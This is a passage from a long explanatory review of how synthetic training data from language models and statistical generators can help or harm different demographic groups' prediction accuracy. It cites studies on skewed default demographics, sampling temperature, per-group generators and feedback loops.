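This can cause harm even when the synthetic records are accurate. Suppose a hospital trains one model on 1,000 White, 100 Hispanic and 100 Black patients. The right weight on blood pressure is the same for everyone, but the right weight on blood sugar is 1.0 for White patients, 0.6 for Hispanic patients and 1.4 for Black patients. We can approximate the fitted weight on blood sugar by averaging these values over all the records. This is exact for linear regression if the features vary in the same way within each group, but only rough for logistic regression.

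| Training data | Fitted weight on blood sugar | Error for Hispanic patients | Error for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records only | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 900 synthetic Hispanic records added | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 900 synthetic Black records added as well | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The Hispanic records follow the true Hispanic pattern perfectly, but they make the model worse for Black patients. Adding the same number of Black records undoes both this harm and the benefit to Hispanic patients, because the weight returns to its original value. The three groups are now equal in size, but a single weight still cannot fit all of them.

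The Framingham experiment could not show this effect between Hispanic and Black participants, because no model learned from both.

Giving each group its own weights would keep one group's records from affecting another's predictions, but each weight would be estimated from fewer records. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, describe a range of compromises in which each group's weights equal a shared value plus a departure, and fitting penalizes large departures. Too strong a penalty biases the estimates for an unusual group, while too weak a penalty makes the estimates for a small group unstable.

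### Bias, variance and noise

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen and colleagues give exact definitions of the bias, variance and noise that make up a performance gap. Imagine training the same type of model on many different samples of the same size. For a given patient, the "main" prediction is the one that most of these models make. The optimal prediction is the best that anyone could make from the recorded features. For a model that answers yes or no, three quantities follow:

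- Noise is how often the optimal prediction is wrong.
- Bias is the error of the main prediction, measured against the optimal one.
- Variance is how often an individual model departs from the main prediction.

Chen and colleagues prove that a group's expected error is the sum of the three, averaged over its members. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is therefore

| (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |

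where N, B and V are the groups' noise, bias and variance. For yes-or-no predictions, the averages need some adjustments of sign. For example, variance counts as a benefit for patients whose main prediction is wrong, because a model that departs from a wrong answer gives the right one.

The blood pressure example fits this scheme, with squared errors in place of wrong answers. Noise is zero because the researcher is estimating an average, not predicting an individual's reading. Before augmentation, each group has a variance of 0.0100 and no bias. Afterwards, the variance is 0.0009 in both groups, but the bias term is 0.0021 in Group A and 0.0331 in Group B. Since the variances are equal, the whole gap of 0.031 between the groups comes from bias.

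Synthetic records cannot reduce noise, because they add no new measurements of real patients. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can close the performance gap without new information or extra bias or variance.

Chen and colleagues tested how much adding real records can narrow a gap. They trained models on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The models missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. When the researchers increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the difference in miss rates fell by 40%. They estimated that a difference of about 0.04 would remain even with unlimited data. The added records were real and came from the same census, so δ was zero. Synthetic records might not narrow the gap as much.

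The same researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, yet the model's error rates for them were very different. Neither a group's size nor its death rate was enough to predict how accurate the model would be for that group.

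### When a group's share of the data matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, propose a way to tell in advance whether a group needs more of its own records. They studied neural networks that were fine-tuned, meaning trained further after some initial training. Each network turns an image or text into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, and its last layer makes a prediction from that list. Their latent separation hypothesis is that a group's share of the fine-tuning data matters more when the network represents that group differently from others.

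They measured separation by comparing patients with the same outcome, so that a difference in disease rates would not affect the result. Their main measure was total variation distance, which is 0 if two groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions do not overlap.

They also proved a limit on how much the groups' shares can matter. Suppose the distance is at most ε for both sick and well patients, and a developer trains two different last layers on the same representation. If accuracy is measured as the average of the accuracies on sick and well patients, each group's accuracy differs between the two models by at most 2ε plus the difference in overall accuracy. For example, if ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, no group's accuracy can change by more than four percentage points.

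The proof does not depend on how the developer trained the last layers, so the limit also applies if the developer trained one of them on synthetic records. Synthetic data can therefore make such a model much better for one group and much worse for another only if the representation separates the groups. But if the representation includes a group indicator, as the inputs in the GPT-4 Turbo study did, the distance is 1 and the limit is useless.

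Alloula and colleagues built 11 fine-tuning sets for each pair of groups, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps while keeping the total number of records fixed. The tasks included detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, identifying malignant skin lesions and recognising toxic online comments. The table covers the experiments in which the researchers retrained the whole network. It gives the average change in a group's AUROC as its share rose from 0% to 100%, estimated by fitting a straight line to the results.

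| Task | How the researchers split the data | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.016 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.012 |
| Chest X-rays | Women or men | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-White | 0.001 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 0.077 |
| Skin lesions | Women or men | 0.032 |
| Toxic comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 0.089 |
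| Toxic comments | Mentions race or not | 0.041 |

On chest X-rays, a model trained entirely on one sex did almost as well on the other. The type of scanner mattered more than sex or race, though its effect was also small. On skin lesions, sex made a noticeable difference. So whether a demographic group needs its own records depends on the task as well as the group.

Separation predicted these differences fairly well. When the researchers retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, its correlation with sensitivity to group shares ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. They also tested three common explanations for why a group benefits most from extra data: it was rare in the original training data, the model initially did badly on it, or its outcomes were unbalanced. None held across all the datasets. On toxic comments, however, poor initial performance and unbalanced outcomes correlated with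 sensitivity at least as strongly as separation did elsewhere, so separation may not be the only cause.

The researchers also trained a chest X-ray model to represent groups more similarly. Separation fell by about 13%, and the model's sensitivity to group shares disappeared. This suggests that separation causes the sensitivity. However, overall accuracy also fell, from 79% to 74%, and a less accurate model might be less sensitive for other reasons.

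The measurements can also understate the distance that the proof requires. The researchers calculated the distance for each number in the representation separately and averaged the results, but two groups can look similar on every number taken alone and still differ in how the numbers combine. The average is therefore better evidence of which groups are more separated than of how much accuracy could change.

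Alloula and colleagues then fine-tuned two large models that other developers had trained on more than a million medical images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by scanner type or view raised average group accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. A developer could make the same check before paying for more data. In all of these experiments, though, the researchers replaced real records with other real records. They left augmentation, which enlarges the dataset, to future work, and the records it adds may also misrepresent the group.

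## What a language model generates when the prompt names no group

A request for "10 patients" doesn't specify race, sex or background, but the generated records resemble some people more than others. The examples in the prompt make the records more like the people they describe. Where the examples leave details open, the model fills them in with defaults learned from its training text, and the usual way of sampling from a model favours typical patients over unusual ones.

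### Twenty examples from Framingham

Smolyak and colleagues took the generic prompt's 20 examples from the whole dataset. If "the whole dataset" means all 3,423 Framingham participants in the four groups, rather than only the 1,100 training records of one experiment, then the average number of examples from a group is 20 times that group's share of the participants.

| Group | Participants | Average number among 20 | Chance that none appears |
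|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,927 | 17.1 | almost 0 |
| Hispanic | 215 | 1.3 | 27% |
| Black | 170 | 1.0 | 36% |
| Asian | 111 | 0.6 | 52% |

If 17 of 20 patients show the pattern typical of White participants, the output will tend to follow that pattern even if the records have no race column.

One record gives little information about how blood pressure or diabetes relates to heart disease in a group, and a healthy person's record gives even less. About 10.6% of Black participants, 7.9% of Hispanic participants and 2.0% of White participants had a CHD diagnosis within ten years. About one in ten random draws would therefore include a Black participant with CHD, and about one in ten would include a Hispanic participant with CHD. If the researchers redrew every sample in which nobody had CHD, both figures would rise to about one in five.

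The generic prompt thus gave GPT-4 Turbo about as few examples from Hispanic participants as from Black participants, so the mix of examples can't by itself explain why scores rose for one group and fell for the other.

### How skew passes from the examples to the output

Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, changed a person's race, or both race and outcome, in a fixed fraction of the prompt's example records and measured the effect on the generated data. They used four open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, and put 20 to 100 examples in each prompt. For each setting, they generated 5,000 rows, two per request, and replaced the examples every ten requests.

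They describe the output as a blend, which in simplified form is

output ≈ (1 − α) × default + α × examples

The default is what the model generates from the same prompt with no examples. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how many examples the prompt contains. Suppose 2% of a model's default patients and 6% of the example patients are Hispanic, and α is 0.75. Then 5% of the generated patients will be Hispanic, and a developer who wanted 6% would need 7.3% of the example patients to be Hispanic. Recasens and colleagues offer the blend as a way of thinking and do not estimate α. They fit a straight line to the skew in the output against the skew in the examples. A steeper line means the output follows the examples more closely.

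One of their datasets was COMPAS, which records whether US criminal defendants reoffended. The researchers replaced 30% or 60% of the 80 examples in each prompt with invented African-American defendants who reoffend. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the reoffending rates of African-American defendants and all other defendants in the generated data.

| Generator | Real examples only | 30% replaced | 60% replaced |
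|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 13 | 25 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 38 | 43 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14 | 25 | 41 |
| Qwen-70B | 51 | 72 | 85 |

The gap grew in every model. The transfer persisted even when the researchers removed the instruction to mirror the structure of the examples.

When given real examples, Qwen-70B generated records with a 51-point gap between the reoffending rates of African-Americans and everyone else. Recasens and colleagues also measured this gap in the examples themselves. In 95% of random draws of 80 real records, the African-American rate was between 11 points below and 35 points above the rate for everyone else. A gap of 51 points is outside that range, so much of it must come from the model's default rather than from the prompt.

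That range is also very wide, even though nobody had tampered with the examples. Chance alone can skew a prompt, and with 20 examples instead of 80 the range would be about twice as wide. A developer who reuses one set of 20 examples for every request builds that skew into the whole synthetic dataset. Drawing new examples for each request lets the skew average out, but still leaves small groups with one record in 20.

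### The default patient

Researchers can see a model's default by asking it for patient cases without giving it examples. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for short patient cases for a range of diseases and compared the patients' race and sex with US figures. The cases differed substantially from those figures, even after the researchers set aside prostate cancer and preeclampsia, which affect only one sex.

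Huang, Wu and colleagues extended the test to seven open models in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025). Their prompts named one of 20 diseases but no race or sex. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per disease, producing 20,000 health records per model and 140,000 in total. The table shows the percentage of women among real US patients and in the output of the largest model from each family.

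| Disease | Real patients | Qwen-14B | Llama2-13B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 74.1 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
| Hypertension | 47.8 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Colon cancer | 42.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

Nearly all the generated patients were women for conditions where most real patients are women, and almost none were women for conditions where men are a slight majority. A developer who used these records to study hypertension would have almost no women in the data.

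Race followed a less regular pattern. All seven models generated too few Hispanic patients, falling short by 12 percentage points on average. Some of the smaller models often left race out, which lowers every group's share, but Yi-34B included race in 99.9% of its records and still fell 13 points short. Huang and colleagues also describe Asian patients as under-represented, but the average shortfall was under one point and varied widely, so the evidence for this is much weaker.

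For Black patients, the average obscures errors in opposite directions. Yi-34B made 77% of its hypertension patients Black, compared with about 15% of real ones, but only 0.5% of its multiple sclerosis patients, compared with about 11% of real ones. The smaller Yi-6B under-represented Black patients in every disease. Because the default patient changes with the disease and the model, there is no single default to correct for.

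Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased, but their evidence is fairly thin. They acknowledge that the trend for sex was not statistically significant, and that two of the smaller models showed fewer biases mainly because many of the records they generated were invalid.

Later models have the same problem. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 3 on ten diseases, with 100 cases per disease. They told the models to assign demographics according to real US distributions and to avoid stereotypes. Every model still departed from the real racial distribution for every disease. The chi-square statistic would average about 4 if the cases matched the real distribution, but the models' averages ranged from 152 for GPT-4.1 to 211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The statistic measures the size of the mismatch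 but doesn't show which groups were missing. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

Models don't always default to a member of the majority. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), researchers gave models only the answers to a personality test and asked for a matching persona. Two Llama models produced almost no Latin personas and leaned male, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 leaned female. GPT-4o made 29% of its personas non-binary, a far higher share than in any national population. A developer therefore can't infer a model's default from a country's demographics or from another model's output.

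### African American Language in the training text

Training text can also lack a group's way of speaking. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of training text for African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak. A classifier flagged 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama, a widely used collection. The highest share was 0.18%, in a later version of RedPajama with relatively little filtering.

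Even these figures are probably too high. When three native speakers checked a sample of the flagged documents from C4, a large collection of web pages, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. The share was lowest, at 23%, among the texts that the classifier was most confident about, those it scored above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of rappers. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing.

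Filtering makes the shortage worse. Developers remove text that looks offensive or poorly written before training, and C4's developers used a list of banned words. Deas and colleagues report document counts with and without the list, which imply that it removed about 37% of the documents flagged as containing African American Language but only 8% of all documents. They also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to discard African American Language than mainstream English.

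This shortage matters more for synthetic text, such as patients' messages or transcripts of consultations, than for synthetic tables. A table of blood pressures and diagnoses contains no dialect, and whatever GPT-4 Turbo learned about heart disease in Black Americans presumably came mostly from medical writing in standard English. But a request for "a message from a patient" would probably return mainstream English nearly every time, and a predictor trained on such messages would have few examples of other varieties to learn from. Deas and colleagues could examine only open collections, so the training data of GPT-4o and other closed models may be better or worse.

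### Why typical records crowd out the rest

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software draws a word at random according to those probabilities. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature setting, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 therefore makes likely words more likely and unlikely words less likely. For example, if a model gives a 95% probability to describing the next patient as White and 5% to describing the patient as Black, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the 5% to about 0.3%.

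| Temperature | Share of Black patients generated |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 3.7% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% |

Smolyak and colleagues mostly used 0.9, and Xing and Gouliev used 0.7. This setting, which developers choose for other reasons, can therefore reduce a small group's share by a quarter or more.

Temperature alone can't explain Huang and colleagues' results. Even a temperature of 0.5 would raise a 52% share of men to only 54%. The models must already have given "male" a probability far higher than the real share of men.

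Generating each patient in a separate request adds to the problem, because the prompt doesn't include the earlier patients and the model can't correct for a run of, say, 50 men. This may be why Xing and Gouliev's instruction to follow national distributions failed. One patient can't reflect a population that is 13% Black, and the most probable answer for each patient is a member of the most common group. Asking for ten patients at once, as Smolyak and colleagues did, gives the model some chance to vary them.

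Language models also favour typical values when they generate medical details. Smolyak and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's blood pressures for MIMIC-IV clustered more closely around the average than real ones, though its values for Framingham covered the real range better. This clustering makes the records less useful for training a predictor. In linear regression, if a feature's standard deviation is half as large in synthetic records as in real ones, each synthetic record provides a quarter as much information about that feature's weight. Clustering also leaves out patients with extreme values, who may be the most important for a predictor to identify.

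### Simple and attributed prompts

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) first reported, in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, that simple prompts yield skewed and repetitive training data. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write training texts for classifiers that sort documents by topic. A simple prompt gave only the topic, for example asking for a *New York Times* article about the federal budget. An attributed prompt added random details, such as a subtopic, length, style and continent.

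With simple prompts, 68% of the generated news articles were about North America and 0.69% were about Africa. Part of this skew matches real *New York Times* articles, which also lean heavily towards North America. But real tennis articles were much more often about North America than Oceania, while the generated ones showed the reverse.

The generated news articles were also repetitive. Those from simple prompts used about 20,600 different words, compared with about 70,800 in the real articles, and attributed prompts raised the count only to 21,400. Attributed prompts did make Reddit posts more varied. On a scale where 1 means the same content, two posts on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.82 with simple prompts and 0.47 with attributed prompts, compared with 0.26 for real posts.

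The table shows how accurately a classifier sorted real texts after training on each kind of data.

| Training data | News articles | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Simple prompts only | 75.5% | 57.3% |
| Attributed prompts only | 81.3% | 66.1% |
| Real plus simple prompts | 85.6% | 81.9% |
| Real plus attributed prompts | 87.5% | 84.0% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to augmentation. Texts from simple prompts improved results on news but slightly worsened them on reviews, while texts from attributed prompts improved both. Yu and colleagues also tried raising the temperature for simple prompts but found no significant improvement, so making the output more random did not work as well as varying the instructions.

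With attributed prompts, the developer's program, rather than the model, picks the continent, and the model writes about it. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) used the same idea after GPT-4o gave almost every patient an allergy to penicillin. The pipeline now picks each patient's allergy at random according to national rates and puts it in the prompt.

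The developer then has to decide which distribution to draw from. Yu and colleagues chose among six continents at random, which made coverage roughly even but unlike a real newspaper's. Drawing patients' race the same way would control how many records each group gets but wouldn't ensure that the records are accurate. Naming a group can also introduce stereotypes. In *Almost Clinical* (2026), a Llama model filled the records of Afro-Caribbean patients with references to drugs.

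### From skewed records to worse predictions

There is good evidence that models generate skewed and repetitive data when the prompt names no group, but it is mostly an inference that this makes a predictor worse for a particular group. Xing and Gouliev, like Huang and colleagues, counted patients but trained no predictors on them. Deas and colleagues studied the text that goes into language models, not the records they generate. Yu and colleagues did train classifiers, but measured accuracy over all topics rather than for groups of people.

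Recasens and colleagues come closest to testing the whole process from prompt to predictor. They trained predictors on the generated COMPAS records and tested them on real defendants. As the share of invented examples rose, predictors became more likely to flag African-American defendants than others, and the gap in true positive rates grew. Overall F1 scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both effects.

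But these researchers planted a false link between race and reoffending, which is a more direct attack than supplying an unrepresentative sample of true records. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the main results on data from Granite-8B, the gap in flagging rates for a random forest rose from 12 to 29 points when 60% of the examples were invented. In a separate comparison of four types of predictor, apparently in the same setting, the random forest's gap fell from 52 to 41 points, while the other three gaps rose.

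The number of generated patients from a group seems to be a poor guide to whether the group benefits from the synthetic data. Hispanic patients were the group most consistently missing from the output of Huang and colleagues' seven models, yet Hispanic participants in Framingham gained from generic records. Black participants were the group whose scores fell, although several of the seven models over-represented Black patients for hypertension, a major risk factor for heart disease. This comparison is loose, because GPT-4 Turbo is a different model and was given real examples to follow, and the Black losses may be chance. How accurately the records link risk factors to disease in a group may matter more than how many of its patients they include.

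## How generator errors differ between groups

A generator can produce plenty of records for a group and still get that group's patterns wrong. The causes are hard to study in a language model because nobody can list the patterns it can reproduce. They are easier to study in a statistical generator, which measures how often attributes occur together in a real dataset and draws new records from those frequencies, so researchers know exactly which patterns it can represent.

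Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) used these generators in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* to compare the effects of a group's size, the complexity of its patterns and the noise that developers add to protect privacy. They also gave each group its own generator, which usually made the records much more realistic but often made predictors trained on them worse for Black men.

### Measuring what each group loses

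Andrey and colleagues define disparate impact as a difference in what groups lose when synthetic data replace real data. (Lawyers usually apply the term to unequal decision rates, for example in hiring.)

Write D for the real training data, D̃ for the synthetic data and D′ₖ for real test records from group k. The function f turns a dataset into something a researcher can evaluate, such as a predictor trained on it. The function u scores the result on one group, for instance by AUROC. The change for group k is then

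Δₖ = u(f(D̃), D′ₖ) − u(f(D), D′ₖ)

The generator has no disparate impact if |Δₖ − Δₛ| ≤ τ for every pair of groups k and s, where τ is the largest difference the developer will tolerate.

Suppose a predictor trained on real data has an AUROC of 0.85 in Group A and 0.78 in Group B. One trained on synthetic data scores 0.83 and 0.76. Both groups lose 0.02, so the generator has no disparate impact, although the 0.07 gap between the groups remains. If Group B's score fell to 0.70 instead, Group B would lose 0.06 more than Group A.

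This definition uses the real data as the standard, so a generator that reproduced the data perfectly would satisfy it, whatever biases the data contained. A generator that harmed every group equally would also satisfy it.

Andrey and colleagues replaced the real data altogether, but the formula also works for augmentation if f(D̃) is a predictor trained on the mixture.

### Approximation error, estimation error and privacy noise

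Approximation error arises when a generator can't represent the real pattern, however much data it has. The generators in this study store links between attributes, along with frequencies for the linked attributes. The simplest, MST, allows only a tree, in which a single path joins any two attributes. The study's census data have 12 attributes, so a tree has 11 links to describe 66 pairs. If race is linked only to occupation, generated Black and White people in the same occupation will have the same distribution of education, even if real Black and White people do not. Such errors differ between groups when the links fit one group's pattern better than another's.

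Estimation error arises because the frequencies come from a limited sample. If 10% of a group has a certain combination of attributes, the estimated share has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 records from that group and 3 points with 100.

Developers deliberately add noise to protect privacy. Under differential privacy, adding one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. With ε = 1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to a count, which is 0.14% of a count of 1,000 but 14% of a count of 10. The noise in a real generator is larger because the generator divides ε among many counts.

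### Populations with known patterns

To separate these causes, Andrey and colleagues first invented populations in which each person had six yes-or-no attributes, one of which marked the person's group. In the base setting, the two groups were equal in size and similar in complexity. The researchers then reduced one group to 10% of the population, gave it a more complex pattern, or did both. In the more complex pattern, an attribute could depend on three others at once rather than two. They drew ten versions of each setting and sampled 40,000 records from each.

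When one group was smaller, every generator matched that group's data less closely. Even the most accurate generator, PrivBayes with very weak privacy protection, was consistently worse for the smaller group, though by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the groups were equal in size but one was more complex, MST nearly always matched the complex group less well. AIM, a more flexible generator, did not have this disparity without privacy noise, because it could represent both groups' patterns. With strong privacy protection (ε = 1), AIM also matched the complex group less well.

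AIM matched the group less well when the group was both small and complex than when it was only small, even without privacy noise. AIM could represent the complex pattern, so Andrey and colleagues think it selected links that suited the majority because the small group's records had too little influence. Using a separate generator for each group reduced the disparity to about the level caused by small size alone, which supports their explanation.

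### More realistic census records

Andrey and colleagues then used nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, a US census survey. The data covered Black and White people in the five most populous states, with about ten White records for every Black one. For each generator, they compared one model of everyone with separate models of White men, White women, Black men and Black women.

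The table shows the mismatch between real and synthetic records as the total variation distance, averaged over pairs of attributes and multiplied by 100. A score of 12 means that, for an average pair, 12% of the synthetic records would have to change to match the real frequencies. PrivBayes has very weak privacy protection here, and the other generators add no privacy noise. GreedyBayes is closely related to PrivBayes and here lets each attribute depend on up to four others.

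| Generator | White men, shared | White men, separate | Black men, shared | Black men, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 3.17 | 1.55 | 12.03 | 2.98 |
| GreedyBayes | 3.25 | 1.48 | 10.06 | 4.01 |
| PrivBayes | 3.93 | 3.16 | 14.31 | 6.90 |
| MST | 7.55 | 4.81 | 16.04 | 6.91 |

Every shared generator matched the data for Black men far less well than the data for White men. Separate generators improved the match for both groups and removed most of the difference. The shared MST generator got even single attributes wrong for Black men, with an average mismatch of 9.18, which fell to 0.85 with separate generators.

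Sample size can't explain most of the mismatch. The training data included roughly 18,000 Black men, enough to estimate most common combinations well. The shared generators were trained on the same records, but pooled with those of a much larger group.

The shared AIM generator matched Black men better with moderate privacy noise (8.22 at ε = 10) than with none (12.03). Andrey and colleagues had adapted AIM to run without noise, which also changed how it chose its links, so part of the 12.03 may come from their adaptation.

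Strong privacy protection can cancel the advantage of separate generators. At ε = 1, MST's mismatch for Black men was 16.32 with a shared generator and 16.42 with separate ones, because each separate generator had fewer records to offset the noise added for privacy.

### Worse predictions from better records

The researchers also trained a predictor of income level on each synthetic dataset and tested it on real people. The table shows each group's drop in AUROC relative to a predictor trained on real data, again multiplied by 100.

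| Generator | White men, shared | White men, separate | Black men, shared | Black men, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| GreedyBayes | 3.06 | 1.37 | 4.02 | 1.94 |
| PrivBayes | 1.53 | 0.85 | 2.18 | 3.41 |
| MST | 7.94 | 7.29 | 8.02 | 16.17 |

With MST, separate generators more than halved the mismatch for Black men but doubled the drop in their AUROC. Their AUROC was 0.87 with real training data, 0.79 with the shared generator and 0.71 with separate generators.

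Andrey and colleagues tested 14 combinations of generator and settings. Separate generators reduced the loss for White men in 13 of them and increased it for Black men in 11. The difference between the most and least affected groups grew in 10. AIM did best overall, and at ε = 100 its separate generators reduced the loss for all four groups.

A better average match can lead to worse predictions of income. Each separate generator modelled ten attributes, which form 45 pairs, and at most nine of those pairs include income, so a generator can improve its average match a great deal without describing income any better. In a tree of ten attributes, each attribute has fewer than two links on average. If MST's tree for Black men linked income only to working hours, the synthetic records would relate education to income only to the extent that education goes with hours, and a predictor would learn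 too little about education. Andrey and colleagues suggest that separate generators miss some information that a shared one captures, but they did not check which links were missing.

### Fitting each group or pooling the data

A generator trained on only one group can fit that group's own pattern, but it cannot learn from other groups' records, which would help wherever the patterns are similar. Suppose 10% of a large group and 12% of a small one have diabetes. A generator trained on the pooled data will put the small group's rate close to 10%, an error of about two percentage points. A separate estimate from 100 of the small group's records has a standard error of 3.2 points, so pooling is better. With 1,000 records, the standard error falls to 1.0 point and the separate estimate is better. If the small group's true rate were 20%, the separate estimate would be better even with 100 records.

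The balance of bias and variance that decides whether synthetic records help a group also applies inside the generator. A generator estimates many frequencies at once, and pooling data across groups may improve some of these estimates but not others. The more detail it has to capture, the more data it needs. Two attributes with ten values each have 100 combinations, and three have 1,000. A generator trained on one group alone could estimate the frequencies of many of these combinations from the records of 18,000 Black men, but not from the 100 minority records in a Framingham training set.

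Andrey and colleagues regard their separate generators as a baseline and suggest that better methods could also draw on the full dataset.

### Small subgroups and averaging over generators

A generator's output also depends on chance in its training. *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar, 2023) examined how this affects small subgroups, using Covid-19 records from Mexico and CTGAN, a neural network that generates tables. A predictor trained on one synthetic dataset was about as accurate overall as one trained on real data, but less accurate for most small subgroups. These subgroups were rare categories of individual features, so not necessarily demographic groups.

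The researchers then trained 20 generators on the same real data from different random starting points, trained a predictor on each generator's output, and averaged the predictions. On the small subgroups, this average consistently beat the predictor trained on real data. The table shows the overall AUROC.

| Training method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Real data | 0.928 |
| One synthetic dataset, one predictor | 0.869 |
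| One synthetic dataset, 20 predictors averaged | 0.895 |
| 20 synthetic datasets merged | 0.895 |
| 20 synthetic datasets, one predictor each, averaged | 0.942 |

The best result came from averaging predictors trained on data from different generators, whose random errors partly cancelled out. Adding only more predictors or only more records was not enough.

Averaging the output of several generators can't remove an error they all share. All seven language models that Huang and colleagues tested produced too few Hispanic patients, so combining their output would preserve the shortage. Some of the models produced too many Black patients and others too few, so those errors would partly cancel. Generating 20 datasets with one model would probably help less, since the same defaults would shape all of them.

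Neural generators can also get the sizes of groups wrong. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three generators on MIMIC-III, an older version of the hospital database that Smolyak and colleagues used. Many combinations of age, race and sex were too common or too rare in the output. Adding a small number of records for the rare combinations before training improved the balance.

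### Repeated training on synthetic data

Errors can build up if developers train each new generator on the output of the last one. Suppose a group makes up 5% of real records, and each generator learns the proportions in its training data perfectly but runs at a temperature of 0.9. The group's share falls to 3.7% after one round, 0.7% after five and 0.02% after ten. If half of each training set is real data, the share in the output settles at about 2.7%.

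In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a series of image generators, each entirely on its predecessor's output. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, one gender eventually disappeared from the images. But the outcome was hard to predict from the original data. On FairFace, another set of photographs, the images deteriorated but the groups stayed balanced.

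Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline in experiments on coloured digits. Selecting more balanced training batches for the generators also preserved groups better, but it exposed the small groups' images to more rounds of copying. Wyllie and colleagues describe training only on the previous generator's output as a worst case. Amplification is not inevitable, and Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found in *Data Feedback Loops* that it depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. The temperature example fails that condition because a temperature below 1 favours common answers.

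In a later experiment, described in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 real biographies and then on biographies it had generated itself. One type of prompt was group-unaware. It named a profession, such as nurse, and gave three real examples, but did not mention gender. The other type supplied the opening words of a real biography, which often revealed the person's gender.

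The researchers asked the model to choose which of two professions matched each real biography. For each profession, they compared how often the model was right for men and for women. The typical gap, measured as the root mean square over 28 professions, was 13.2 percentage points after training on the real biographies.

| Prompt and training method | Gap after one synthetic round | Largest gap | Gap after five rounds |
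|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples, restarting each round | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Three examples, continuing each round | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Opening words, restarting each round | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Opening words, continuing each round | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |

With repeated training on the real biographies, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points, so the increase seems to come from the synthetic text rather than extra training. Much of the increase appeared in the first round, which matters for developers who generate data only once.

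In the second row, the gap nearly returned to its starting point, but the model chose the right profession 72% of the time, down from 80%, and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell to about the level of guessing. The gap also moved up and down by several points between rounds, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance. Proskurina and colleagues warn that much larger models may behave differently.

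### Applying the results to language models

Andrey and colleagues expect approximation and estimation error to matter for neural generators too, but say the two will be harder to tell apart. Estimation error applies most directly to language models. A generic Framingham prompt includes only about one Black participant, so the model has to fill in most of that group's pattern from its training text.

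The analogy is looser for approximation error, because MST can't represent some patterns even with unlimited data, whereas a language model can write almost any table. The model's defaults can distort a group's records in a similar way, but experiments by Recasens and colleagues suggest that better examples may override them. Ordinary prompting adds no privacy noise.

A group-specific prompt is only partly like a separate generator, because its examples come from one group but the language model still uses what it has learned about all groups. This might avoid the loss of information that Andrey and colleagues suspect in separate generators, or it might bring in patterns from larger groups. Their experiments can't show which happens, since they used only statistical generators and tables of categorical data. The MST result still gives developers a reason to test predictors on real members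 of each group, even when a group-specific prompt produces more realistic records.

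## Does naming the group in the prompt help?

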